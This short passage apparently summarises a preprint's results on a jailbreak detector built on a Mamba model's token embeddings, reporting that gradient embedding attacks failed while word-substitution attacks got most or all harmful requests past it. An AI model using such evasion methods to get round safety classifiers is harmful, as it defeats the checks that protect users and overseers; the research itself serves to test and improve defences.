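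The proof doesn't cover the preprint's other model, a nonlinear jailbreak detector that reads token embeddings from a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. The detector caught 517 of 520 harmful requests in a standard collection. In a test on 20 requests, a gradient attack that could change the embeddings by a length of at most 0.5 got none past it. Word substitutions were much more effective. In a test on 30 plainly worded harmful requests, an attacker who saw only the detector's scores got 28 past it, and one with access to its gradients got all 30 past it.
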